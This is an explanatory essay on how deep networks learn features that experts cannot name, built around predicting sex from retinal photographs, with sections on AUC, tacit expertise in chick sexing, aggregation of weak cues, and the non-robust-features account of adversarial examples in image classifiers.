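# Accurate models whose features experts cannot name, and when to trust them

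## How a neural network chooses its own features

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as scans into healthy and diseased. Engineers long built classifiers by deciding in advance what the program should measure. Deep neural networks, which now do most image recognition, learn what to measure during training. Developers supply examples with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the network until its answers come close to those. Some of the quantities the network learns to compute from each image match nothing that specialists have described, yet the network can still be highly accurate. In that case, people deciding whether to use it can check how often its answers are right, but they can't check why.

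Eye medicine offers an unusually clear comparison because researchers have tackled one task in both ways. The task is to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It has no clinical use, but it became well known because eye doctors had not thought it possible.

### Features that experts chose

A feature is any quantity computable from an input. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2023) uses 54 features computed from each retinal photograph. They include the angles of the main arteries and veins around the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Another is the disc's shortest diameter divided by its longest, which measures how oval it is. Others are the average red, green and blue intensities inside small circles around the disc and at the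 fovea, the point of sharpest vision.

These numbers then went into a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The method finds the weights but cannot add a 55th measurement. A person can then see from the weights which measurements mattered and whether each raised or lowered the probability.

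Most of the measurements were weak on their own. Among schoolchildren aged eleven and a half, only five of the 54 differed significantly between boys and girls, and even on those five the two groups overlapped. All 54 together reached an AUC of 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method does somewhat better for adults. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.80 from 42 measurements on 1,653 eyes.

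### Features that training produces

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) gave their network the colour values of the pixels and, during training, the correct label, but no measurements. Its AUC for predicting sex was 0.97. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) reached 0.93 with a commercial service that let doctors train a network without writing code.

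The gap between 0.97 and 0.80 suggests that learned features help, but it does not isolate their effect. Poplin and colleagues trained on about 1.78 million photographs, a thousand times as many as the 2026 regression used, and the two sets came from different populations. Some of the advantage may come from the extra data.

The network passes the pixels through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those in the layer before. In photographs of everyday objects, the first layer typically responds to edges at particular places and angles, the second to arrangements of edges, and later layers to parts of objects and then to whole objects (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015, *Deep Learning*). Engineers do not design these features, and for many tasks they could not. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) invites the reader to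 try writing a formula that separates dogs from cats using pixel values.

What a layer computes depends on its weights, adjustable numbers of which Poplin and colleagues' network had 22 million. Training sets them as follows.

1. The weights start at random values, so the first predictions are worthless.
2. The network processes a training photograph and outputs a prediction, say a probability of 0.30 that the patient is female.
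3. A formula called the loss compares the prediction with the label and returns a number that is larger the worse the prediction. If the patient is in fact female, one common loss gives −ln(0.30), or about 1.20.
4. An algorithm called back-propagation works out, for every weight in every layer, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply.
5. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. On the same photograph the network might now output 0.31, for a loss of about 1.17.
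6. The procedure repeats over the whole training set, usually many times.

In symbols, step 5 is

new weight = old weight − η × slope,

where the slope is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases, and η (eta), the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. Developers can record every one of these quantities. Simon and colleagues make the point that training hides nothing, and that what defeats understanding is the complexity of millions of weights changing together.

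The last layer is simple. In the notation of Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, the network's final answer is the sign, plus or minus, of

b + w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …

Here x is the photograph, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on are the outputs of the previous layer, the w's are weights and b is a constant. The arithmetic is almost the same as in the regression on vessel angles and disc shapes. But Yamashita and colleagues fixed their f's before they saw any results, whereas the network's f's depend on weights in earlier layers, which step 5 also changes. In this sense the network "chooses" its features, without any deliberation.

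How much a network's features change during training depends on the set-up. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 artificial neurons learns to imitate a fixed network of three. When the larger network's output was scaled down, its neurons' weights grew and aligned with those of the three. When its output was scaled up, the weights hardly moved, but the error still fell. In that case the network worked like a regression, learning how much weight to give features that were set at random at the start.

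### What makes a feature useful

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a real number. The definition is deliberately broad and covers the ovality of the optic disc, how furry an animal looks, and any arbitrary combination of pixel values that no language has a word for. Simon and colleagues list finding a more exact definition of the features that networks learn among the field's open problems, so this one is best treated as a working definition.

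Some features help with prediction and others do not. Let the label y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and rescale each feature so that its average is 0 and its variance, the average of its square, is 1. A feature f is then ρ-useful, for some positive number ρ (rho), if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ.

E is the average over all the cases the data source could produce. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign and negative when their signs differ. A positive average therefore means the feature tends to be high for one class and low for the other. If the average is negative, reversing the feature's sign makes it useful.

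Four invented photographs illustrate the calculation. The feature is the green intensity near the optic disc, and photographs of women's eyes are labeled +1. The raw values have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, so rescaling means subtracting 50 from each value and dividing the result by 5.

| Photograph | Label y | Raw green value | f(x) | y · f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 57 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
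| B | +1 | 49 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| C | −1 | 51 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| D | −1 | 43 | −1.4 | 1.4 |

The last column adds up to 2.4, so the average over the four cases is 0.6. If these were the only cases, the feature would be ρ-useful for any ρ up to 0.6. The highest possible ρ is 1. The feature points the wrong way for photographs B and C, but it is still useful on average.

The measure misses some information. For example, if very high and very low green values both indicated women, the average could be zero. A network can capture this information by computing another feature, such as the distance from the middle value, which would be useful under the definition.

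### Why training favours prediction and nothing else

The simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider is the average of y times the network's final sum, with a minus sign in front, so that agreement with the labels makes the loss smaller. Multiplied out, it reads

loss = −b · E[y] − w₁ · E[y · f₁(x)] − w₂ · E[y · f₂(x)] − …

A feature affects the loss only through its average product with the label. For the green feature this average is 0.6, so raising its weight by 1 lowers the loss by 0.6. Any other feature with the same average would lower the loss by the same amount, whether it tracked the colour of the retina or some quirk of the camera.

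In practice, networks use more complicated losses that also depend on how features overlap, but the conclusion still holds. If two features give the same number on every training photograph, swapping one for the other changes none of the predictions, so it doesn't change any loss that compares predictions with labels. Such a loss has no term for whether a feature has a name, whether people can see it, or whether it has any causal connection with the outcome. Ilyas and colleagues use this argument to explain why networks pick up non-robust features, which are predictive patterns whose link to the label can be reversed by changes too small for people to notice.

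Whether a network uses a feature depends on how easily it can extract the feature from the input, as well as on how well the feature predicts the label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call this ease of extraction "availability" in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They trained a standard image network on generated images containing a circle and a square, each with a colour that hinted at the label. When the circle covered more pixels, the network relied on it more than an ideal classifier would, even when the square's colour was the better guide. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that measured availability rises with a feature's correlation with the true label, so the two factors may be hard to separate in practice. A large patch of colour is easy for a network to extract for arithmetic reasons, and neither availability nor predictive value depends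 on whether people can describe the feature.

### Test accuracy and AUC

A network with 22 million weights could do well on its training photographs by memorising them. Developers therefore hold back some labelled examples, called the test data, and measure performance on those. Medical papers often call these examples the validation set. Poplin and colleagues trained on 80% of the patients from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and tested on the other 20%. They also set aside a small part of the training portion and stopped training once performance on it no longer improved. Korot and colleagues kept each person's photographs together, in either the training data or the test data, because the network might otherwise have recognised a patient's left eye from having trained on the right.

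Test accuracy is the share of test examples that the model gets right. Korot and colleagues report 86.5% on 1,287 photographs, or roughly 1,113 correct answers.

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model ranks cases. As *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) explains, it equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. If a model gives two sick patients scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy patients 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The sick patient scores higher in five of them, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

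Accuracy on the same five patients depends on the cutoff score above which a patient counts as sick. The model gets three of five right (60%) with a cutoff of 0.5, and four right (80%) with a cutoff of 0.35. The AUC is the same in both cases because the ranking of the patients does not change.

When one class is rare, accuracy and AUC can differ widely. Poplin and colleagues also tried to predict heart attacks and similar events within five years, and their test group of 12,026 people had only 150 such events. A program that answered "no event" for everybody would have been almost 99% accurate but had an AUC of 0.5. Their network had an AUC of 0.70, about the same as an established risk calculator.

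AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it can't show whether the predicted risks are accurate. If every score were halved, the AUC would stay the same, but a patient whose true risk is 40% would now get a figure of 20%. For this reason, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends reporting AUC together with a check of predicted probabilities against actual frequencies and a measure of whether the model leads to better decisions.

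### Describable and dependable

It is easy to confuse whether people can describe a learned feature with whether its link to the outcome will last where and when people will use the model. A feature counts as named if experts can describe it well enough for another person to find and use it, as they can with the ovality of the optic disc.

A feature can predict well in one set of data and fail in another. If a clinic photographs most of its male patients with an older camera that produces darker pictures, brightness will predict sex in its data. Brightness is easy to describe, but the link would vanish once the clinic replaced the camera. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. A shortcut can still meet the definition of usefulness, because E[y · f(x)] is an average over one source of data. Testing on other photographs from the same clinic would not expose it, because they share the flaw.

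The patterns behind the 0.97, by contrast, held across two very different groups, although eye doctors at the time could not say what the patterns were. Poplin and colleagues obtained that figure both on UK Biobank, whose participants are mostly white and fairly healthy, and on patients of an American eye-screening service, who were mostly Hispanic and mostly diabetic and whose clinics used several makes of camera. The network had trained on other patients from both sources, which makes the test easier than a wholly new population would be.

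Korot and colleagues tested their network on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which had supplied none of the training data. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. Most of the loss came from eyes with damage at or near the fovea, where the network was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 85.4% for the other eyes. The researchers could measure where the network was less accurate, but they could not say which features it was using.

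## What it means that experts cannot name a feature

Korot and colleagues could not say which features their network used to tell men's retinas from women's. Perhaps nobody had yet looked for the difference. Eye doctors may respond to it without being able to describe it, or it may be too faint for human eyes. The network might also be adding up hundreds of slight differences rather than using a single one. The chance that experts will eventually name the feature depends on which explanation is right, and researchers can test for each of them.

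| Why the feature has no name | Test | Result that supports this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has looked for it | Measure candidate features on fresh examples | A describable measurement predicts the label, and other people can find and use it |
| Experts use it but cannot put it into words | Have experts classify examples unaided, then ask them how they did it | They do clearly better than chance but cannot explain how |
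| People cannot perceive it | Give people labelled examples and feedback, and show them where to look | They stay at chance, while a network or instrument succeeds on the same pictures |
| It is a sum of many weak cues | Measure the cues singly and together, then remove them one at a time | Each cue barely beats guessing, the total does well, and no single removal matters much |

Failing to find a name for a feature is weak evidence that none exists, since the next measurement somebody tries may be the right one. People have kept poultry for thousands of years and have always had reason to tell male chicks from female ones, but nobody found a usable visible sign until the 1920s. Tests on people can mislead too, because someone who fails with a small, dim photograph may succeed with an enlarged one. The explanations can also overlap, since a model might add up many weak cues, some of which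 people cannot see.

### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but cannot explain. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives the example of someone who can ride a bicycle but cannot explain how they keep their balance. Similarly, most people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to find the friend.

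*The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) collects cases from working life. When Britain began training people to identify aircraft in 1940, the enthusiasts who were already good at it did not know how they had learned the skill or how to teach it. Experienced bird-watchers can identify a distant bird by its general look, which they call its "jizz", without making out any particular feature.

Philosophers' favorite example is the chick sexer. Egg producers have no use for male birds, and a rooster's comb appears only about a month after hatching, so hatcheries employ people to sort day-old chicks by sex by examining the cloaca, the opening under the tail. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed five professionals who had done this full-time for 18 to 36 years. They reported sorting about 960 birds an hour with 99.4% accuracy at their best. The figures are believable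 because hatcheries paid them for each correctly sorted bird and kept careful records. They had needed about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy and more than three years to reach their best. Yet sexers often say they don't know how they decide. Horsey quotes one who said, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel".

To find out what the professionals were responding to, Biederman and Shiffrar watched a man who had sexed about 55 million chicks over 50 years, and had him circle the critical spot in a set of photographs. He circled the bead, a swelling about the size of a pinhead. The researchers compared the circled beads and noticed that the males' bulged outwards, while the females' were flat or hollow. They sketched the two shapes, and he agreed that this was the difference.

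They then tested whether the description helped other people. Thirty-six students and staff with no experience of the task judged 18 photographs, nine of each sex. Half of them then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bead and which shapes to expect, while the other half read nothing. Everyone then judged the pictures again in a different order, without being told which of their earlier answers were right.

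| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Five professionals | 72% | – |

A minute of instruction did not make the novices better chick sexers than the professionals. The photographs came from a collection of rare and difficult types, and a professional with a live chick can press on the bead to see its shape more clearly. When the researchers weighted each picture by how common its type is, the gap narrowed, with expected scores rising to 84.1% for the professionals and 89.8% for the instructed novices. Both scores are well below the 99% that the professionals reach at work.

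Comparing the answers picture by picture is more informative than comparing averages. Before instruction, the correlation between the novices' accuracy on each picture and the professionals' was 0.21. Afterwards it was 0.82, so the novices had begun to miss the same pictures as the professionals. That would be surprising if the professionals relied on something quite different from the shape of the bead. The evidence is limited because there were only five professionals, and the two groups of novices came from different universities instead of being assigned at random. But a difference between universities seems unlikely to explain why one group improved by more than 23 points while the other got slightly worse.

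Some of the professionals could also put part of the difference into words, describing males as "round" and females as "pointy". Much of what they knew could be written on one sheet of paper, but none could recall seeing a simple diagram of the difference during training, which had consisted of sorting live birds while an expert checked the results.

Horsey argues that such judgements generally depend on separate cues that people cannot observe themselves using, even when they feel they are recognising a whole. For example, skilled readers feel that they take in words at a glance. But when experimenters asked people whether a word named a flower, they often wrongly accepted "rows", which sounds like "rose", so they must have been converting letters into sounds. Horsey also tells a story about bird-watchers who gathered to see a wader whose jizz, or overall impression, none of them recognised.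 When it landed nearby, they saw that it was a common species that had lost its tail.

An expert's inability to describe a feature is therefore weak evidence that no description exists. An outsider may be able to find one by comparing cases, and can check it by teaching it to novices. This worked for chick sexing because one simple contrast in shape was enough to sex most chicks, but some tasks have no such contrast.

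### Many weak cues

Suppose a photograph contains many small cues to the patient's sex, each of which points to the right answer 55% of the time. A doctor who used only one of them would do little better than chance. Now suppose we take the majority answer across all the cues, and that the cues are independent, meaning that when one is wrong about a photograph, the others are no more likely to be wrong about it.

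If n is an odd number of cues and p is the chance that each is right, the chance that the majority is right is

P = the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k cues are right. For p = 0.55 the results are as follows.

| Number of cues | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

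With 101 cues, the right answer leads by about 10 votes on average. The lead varies by chance from photograph to photograph, with a standard deviation also of about 10. The right answer therefore loses only when the lead falls more than one standard deviation below its average, which happens about 16% of the time. With 1,001 cues, the average lead is 100 votes, but the standard deviation is only about 32. The average lead grows in proportion to the number of cues, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, so the right answer loses less often as cues are added.

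Each of the 1,001 cues might have a name, but the total has no description shorter than the list. No single cue is essential, and taking away two of the 101 lowers accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point. Yamashita and colleagues have named a total of this kind. They call the output of their regression on 42 measurements the "fundus sex index". It averages 0.35 in men and 0.64 in women, but the name refers to the result of a formula, which a doctor can't see by looking at a retina.

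Real cues are seldom independent, and this reduces the benefit a great deal. At the extreme, 1,001 copies of one cue always vote together and are right 55% of the time. For less extreme cases, let r be the correlation between any two cues' votes among photographs of the same sex. A standard result for averages gives the number of independent cues that would be equally informative:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) · r).

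With r = 0.01, a correlation that few studies could detect, 1,001 cues are worth about 91 independent ones, and the majority is right about 83% of the time instead of 99.9%. With r = 0.1, they are worth about ten, and adding more hardly helps because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. Correlated cues tend to be wrong about the same photographs, and a majority vote can correct a cue's mistake only if most of the other cues are right about that photograph.

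*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) mentions a real example in which another team trained ten networks on a small set of retinal photographs to tell a person's sex. The networks had a median AUC of 0.69, and combining them gave an AUC of 0.72. Averaging their scores would have given about 0.94 if their errors had been independent and their scores had followed bell curves, so the networks had presumably learned much the same cues.

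### The search for sex differences in the retina

Ophthalmologists have had little reason to learn to tell a patient's sex from a retina, since they can see the patient. Delavari and colleagues tested whether they had learned it anyway by showing 26 of them 100 pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and asking which was the man's. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time, and 31 people with no experience of such pictures were right 52.0% of the time. Neither result differs reliably from guessing. So the ophthalmologists did not have tacit knowledge of the difference, unlike chick sexers, who can tell a chick's sex but can't explain how.

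Some papers overstate how well networks predict sex by reporting an AUC as an accuracy. Poplin and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.97 and no accuracy figure, but some later papers, including Yamashita and colleagues (2026), give the result as 97% accuracy. Yamashita and colleagues also describe their own AUC of 0.80 as an accuracy. Roa, Beuse and colleagues (2026), in *The German National Cohort*, report both measures for seven standard networks trained on photographs from a large population study. The best network had an AUC of 0.919 and was right 83.6% of the time. If the scores for each sex follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.919 implies an accuracy of 84%, very close to the measured figure. The same calculation gives an accuracy of about 91% for an AUC of 0.97.

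Poplin and colleagues looked for the source of the signal with attribution maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most affected a network's output. The maps for sex mostly marked the optic disc. But the researchers made them with a separate, smaller and less accurate network, so the maps don't directly describe the network that reached 0.97. A map can also mark the disc without showing how it differs between men and women.

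Other eye doctors began to guess, and Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) list some of the guesses in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*. These ranged from the distance between the disc and the fovea to traces of mascara. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues also trained their own network, which was right 82.9% of the time, and used it to test several ideas.

One idea was that the network detected a patchwork in women's light-sensitive cells. Such a patchwork might form because, in a woman with two X chromosomes, only one is active in each cell, and which one varies from cell to cell. Men's eyes would lack it, as would those of women with Turner syndrome, who have only one X chromosome. If the network had relied on the patchwork, it should have classified the eyes of women with Turner syndrome as male. It classified 33 of 36 as female, so the researchers dropped the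 idea.

They also covered small patches of 120 photographs with grey squares to see where this changed the network's output. The area around the disc mattered in 80% of the photographs, and the centre of the macula, the region around the fovea, mattered in about half. They could see no difference between men and women at the macula. The position and size of the disc and fovea, marked in 15,000 photographs, did not separate the sexes either. Near the disc, though, they noticed that the angles between the main blood vessels tended to differ. Yamashita and colleagues had also found a difference in vessel angles, but had started from earlier evidence about the shape of the eyeball. Agreement between two such different approaches makes the finding more credible.

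Knowing about the angles did not help people much. Dieck and colleagues put a quiz online with a tutorial, 50 practice photographs with feedback and 50 test photographs without feedback. The 210 participants averaged 54%, and the best reached about 70%. The photographs that people classified confidently and correctly were not especially the ones the network was confident about, which suggests that people and the network were using different information.

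### From attribution maps to a lesson for doctors

Delavari and colleagues searched more systematically. They trained a network to predict sex from 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes, and it reached an AUC of 0.66 on test photographs from one source and 0.73 on those from another. They then made attribution maps and used a method that alters a photograph until the network rates it as strongly male or strongly female. In the "male" versions, thick vessel-like tubes appeared and the optic disc had sharper edges. The researchers used these pictures as a source of ideas rather than as explanations, and wrote down 14 specific hypotheses, such as that men's retinal vessels have more branches.

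Next they measured all of these on 100 photographs not used in training, and nine of the hypotheses passed a statistical test. They retested those nine on another 400 photographs, correcting for multiple comparisons, and five passed again. The table gives effect sizes (the difference between the male and female averages divided by the standard deviation) for those five and for two that failed.

| Difference in men's eyes | Effect size, 100 photographs | Effect size, 400 photographs | Held up? |
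|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| More branching points | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| More vessel area in the upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Smaller vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |

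The drop from the first column to the second shows a risk in any search of this kind. The largest differences in a small sample are likely to be large partly by chance. A team that had stopped after 100 photographs would have reported a large difference in the optic disc that the bigger sample did not confirm. Even the five differences that passed the test are small, and two of them only just passed.

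The researchers then taught the differences to the same 26 ophthalmologists and 31 novices, who spent about 15 minutes on a presentation and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Both groups then judged 100 pairs without feedback. The ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 51.6% to 65.9% and the novices' from 52.0% to 66.2%, so experience with retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage before or after the training.

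Choosing the man's eye from a pair is the same comparison that the AUC measures, so these scores correspond to AUCs of about 0.66, in the same range as the network's. This doesn't show that people learned everything they could from the network, although Delavari and colleagues take it as consistent with that. People and the network could score equally while using different cues, and the researchers did not report whether both missed the same photographs, which was the most persuasive evidence in the chick study. Everyone also practised with feedback, and no comparison group practised without the descriptions, so some of the improvement may have come from the examples alone. Pairs are also easier to judge than single photographs. A score of 66% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on photographs shown one at a time, so the improvement over the 54% in the earlier quiz is smaller than it first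 appears.

Still, people who could not do the task at all learned to do it a little, and at least some of what they learned has been described in writing.

### What is still unnamed

Later work has not produced a fuller list. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks on eyes with diabetic damage and reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The attribution maps highlighted the macula in women and the disc and outer vessels in men, but the researchers write that the specific features "remain unclear".

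The German data cast doubt on whether men generally have more retinal vessels, which is one of the named differences. Roa and colleagues used automatic software to measure the vessels in more than 27,000 photographs and found only small differences between the sexes. Women had slightly denser vessels, whereas Delavari and colleagues had found more vessel in men. Both results may be right, because the two teams measured different areas of the retina and Roa and colleagues did not correct for the length of the eye.

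The first of the four explanations, that nobody had looked, clearly applied to the retina initially. Researchers who did look found differences that they could describe and, to a small extent, teach. These differences probably account for only part of the signal, since named measurements reach an AUC of 0.80, while large networks reach 0.92 to 0.97.

Many weak cues added together most likely explain much of the remainder. With an effect size between 0.19 and 0.30, the best single cutoff classifies 54% to 56% of people correctly, close to the 55% in the voting example. About 113 independent measurements with an effect size of 0.25 would give an AUC of 0.97. That many independent measurements would be hard to find, since vessel length, branches and branching points all describe the same vessels. Two other results support this explanation. Dieck and colleagues evened out the colours in their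 photographs before training, which removed most of the colour difference that Yamashita and colleagues use, and their network still got 82.9% right. *Shortcut or Overlap* (Sharma, 2026) reports that even a network trained on everyday photographs computes features that carry information about sex when it processes retinal photographs.

None of this rules out cues that people cannot perceive, which are most likely to be at the fovea. Korot and colleagues' network, trained on 84,743 photographs, did much worse on eyes with disease there, yet nobody has described a sex difference at the fovea that people can see in a photograph. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* (2026) reports that women's retinas are thinner across the macula, after allowing for the length of the eye. Thickness might slightly alter a photograph's colour or brightness, but no one has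 shown that a network uses it. Korot and colleagues' network was also right on 77.0% of 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade. The researchers suggest that it used variations in brightness too subtle for people to see. That is possible, but a photograph could be rejected because one part was blurred, and the network might have used ordinary anatomy visible in the rest.

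A more direct test would match men and women on every named measurement and see how far a network's AUC falls. If it stayed near 0.9, the named differences would explain little of the network's accuracy. Dieck and colleagues complained in 2020 that Poplin and colleagues had not shared their network, so outsiders cannot run this test on the original. But Dieck and colleagues have published their own network, and Roa and colleagues offer theirs to approved researchers, along with the vessel and disc measurements for the same eyes.

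## Predictive patterns that people cannot perceive

An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, altered very slightly to make a network get it wrong. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) describes a well-known case in which a change too faint to see led a network to classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues proposed that such errors occur because photographs of one kind of object may share faint patterns that people can't see but that predict the label, even in new photographs. Researchers had at first taken the errors for defects in the networks, perhaps caused by memorising noise in the training data. Under the 2019 explanation, networks learn the faint patterns because training strengthens whatever helps prediction, and an adversary can fool a network by swapping one class's pattern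 for another's. This would also explain why an alteration made for one network often fools others, since networks with similar training data would learn similar patterns. If the explanation is right, networks can predict from things that people cannot perceive, which is one possible reason for their success with retinas.

### Robust and non-robust features

A useful feature f tends to agree in sign with the label y, so the average of y · f(x) is above zero. Ilyas and colleagues ask how much of this agreement is left if an adversary may alter every input in the most damaging way. Let Δ(x) be the set of alterations the adversary may make to x, such as all those that change no pixel by more than a few brightness steps. For some positive number γ (gamma), a useful feature is γ-robustly useful if

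E[ inf y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

Here δ is an alteration from Δ(x), and "inf" is the lowest value the adversary can reach. A useful, non-robust feature passes the ordinary test of usefulness but fails the robust test even when γ is zero, so the adversary can make it indicate the wrong class on average.

Two features can be equally useful but differ greatly in robustness. For example, two sets of pictures might each have 10,000 pixels per picture, with brightness measured in units of each pixel's standard deviation within a class. In the first set, each pixel is on average 0.02 units brighter than the midpoint for one class and 0.02 units darker for the other, and the pixels vary independently. A single pixel identifies the class correctly 50.8% of the time, but the total of all 10,000 does so 97.7% of the time. In the second set, all the pixels in a picture brighten or darken together, by an average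 of 2 units in a direction that depends on the class, so overall brightness is also right 97.7% of the time. An adversary who changes every pixel by 0.05 units, which is three steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale if the standard deviation is 60, could reverse the 0.02-unit shift in the first set but would barely affect the 2-unit shift in the second.

| | Total of many faint differences | Overall brightness |
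|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Right answers | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Usefulness after the worst change | −1.34 | 0.87 |
| Right answers after the worst change | 0.1% | 97.4% |

The adversary's 10,000 changes add up to 500 units. That is enough to overturn the right class's average lead of 200 units in the first set, but not its lead of 20,000 units in the second.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derives a general rule for features that are weighted sums of pixel values:

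worst-case usefulness = usefulness − ε × sensitivity,

where ε (epsilon) is the size of the largest permitted change and the sensitivity is how far the feature moves per unit of the most damaging change. In the invented pictures the sensitivity is 44.7 for the faint differences and 0.447 for overall brightness. Goh built a feature of the fragile kind from real photographs of trucks and frogs by adding up many components that were individually weak.

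Goh also found a gap in the definition. A mixture of a visible, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can count as useful and non-robust, even though all its information comes from the visible part. Meeting the definition therefore does not show that a network uses imperceptible patterns. The evidence for them has to come from experiments.

### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues needed training data in which nothing visible would help a network find the right answer. One source was CIFAR-10, which contains 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as dogs, birds and trucks.

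1. Train an ordinary network on the correctly labelled photographs.
2. Choose a target class for each training photograph, for example "bird" for a photograph of a dog.
3. Adjust the pixels in small steps until the network classifies the photograph as a bird. This is like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. The limit on the total change allows an average of about two brightness steps out of 255.
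4. Label the altered photograph "bird". To a person it still looks like a dog, with the wrong label.
5. Train a new network, starting from random weights, on the altered photographs and their new labels only.
6. Test the new network on untouched photographs with their true labels.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers picked a target class at random for each photograph. In the other, they followed a fixed rule, so that every dog received the same wrong label. They also ran both versions on restricted ImageNet, a set of animal photographs in nine groups.

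| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | 11% |

The fixed-label scores are lower, but they are stronger evidence. With random labels, a photograph's visible content barely predicts its label, so the new network gains little by using it. With fixed labels, the visible content reliably predicts the training label, but that label is wrong on the test. A network that learned rules such as "things shaped like dogs are birds" would score close to zero, well below guessing. The score of 43.7% means that the network learned enough from the alterations to answer correctly often, even though the visible content of every training photograph was misleading.

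This also addresses Goh's mixtures. Altering a mixture would flip only its useless part, and the visible part would still indicate the wrong class, so a network that relied on mixtures would fail the test.

### Objections to the experiment

An alteration might carry traces of visible features as well as faint ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, illustrate this with a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an alteration can move by 0.1. If labels are assigned at random, the feature is unrelated to them at first. Each alteration moves the feature towards the assigned label, so their average agreement becomes 0.1, and a network could learn from this what cats look like. If cats are always labelled as dogs and dogs as cats, the same change only moves the agreement from −1 to −0.9, so the feature still indicates the wrong animal.

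Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage by training a simple classifier on ten provably robust features. These features alone gave 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test photographs with the random-label data, and 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, with the fixed-label data. The 23.5% is a minimum, since more complicated visible features could leak too. Goh compares it with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the result for restricted ImageNet. The total for CIFAR-10, the dataset Goh used, was 63.3%. Leakage could therefore account for a larger share of the random-label result than in Goh's comparison, though it does not explain the fixed-label result.

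Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the alterations were needed. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it got 63.1% of test photographs right, and used its answers to relabel the 50,000 training photographs. After discarding every photograph whose new label was correct, Wallace trained a second network on the remaining 18,768. It got 49.7% of the test photographs right, although all its training labels were wrong and the photographs were unaltered. Wrong labels can be informative because they can reflect associations that often give the right answer, such as the one between green backgrounds and frogs that leads a network to label a horse on grass as a frog. Wallace concludes that the relabelling experiment is a form of distillation, in which a network is trained on another network's answers and so learns what that network has learned.

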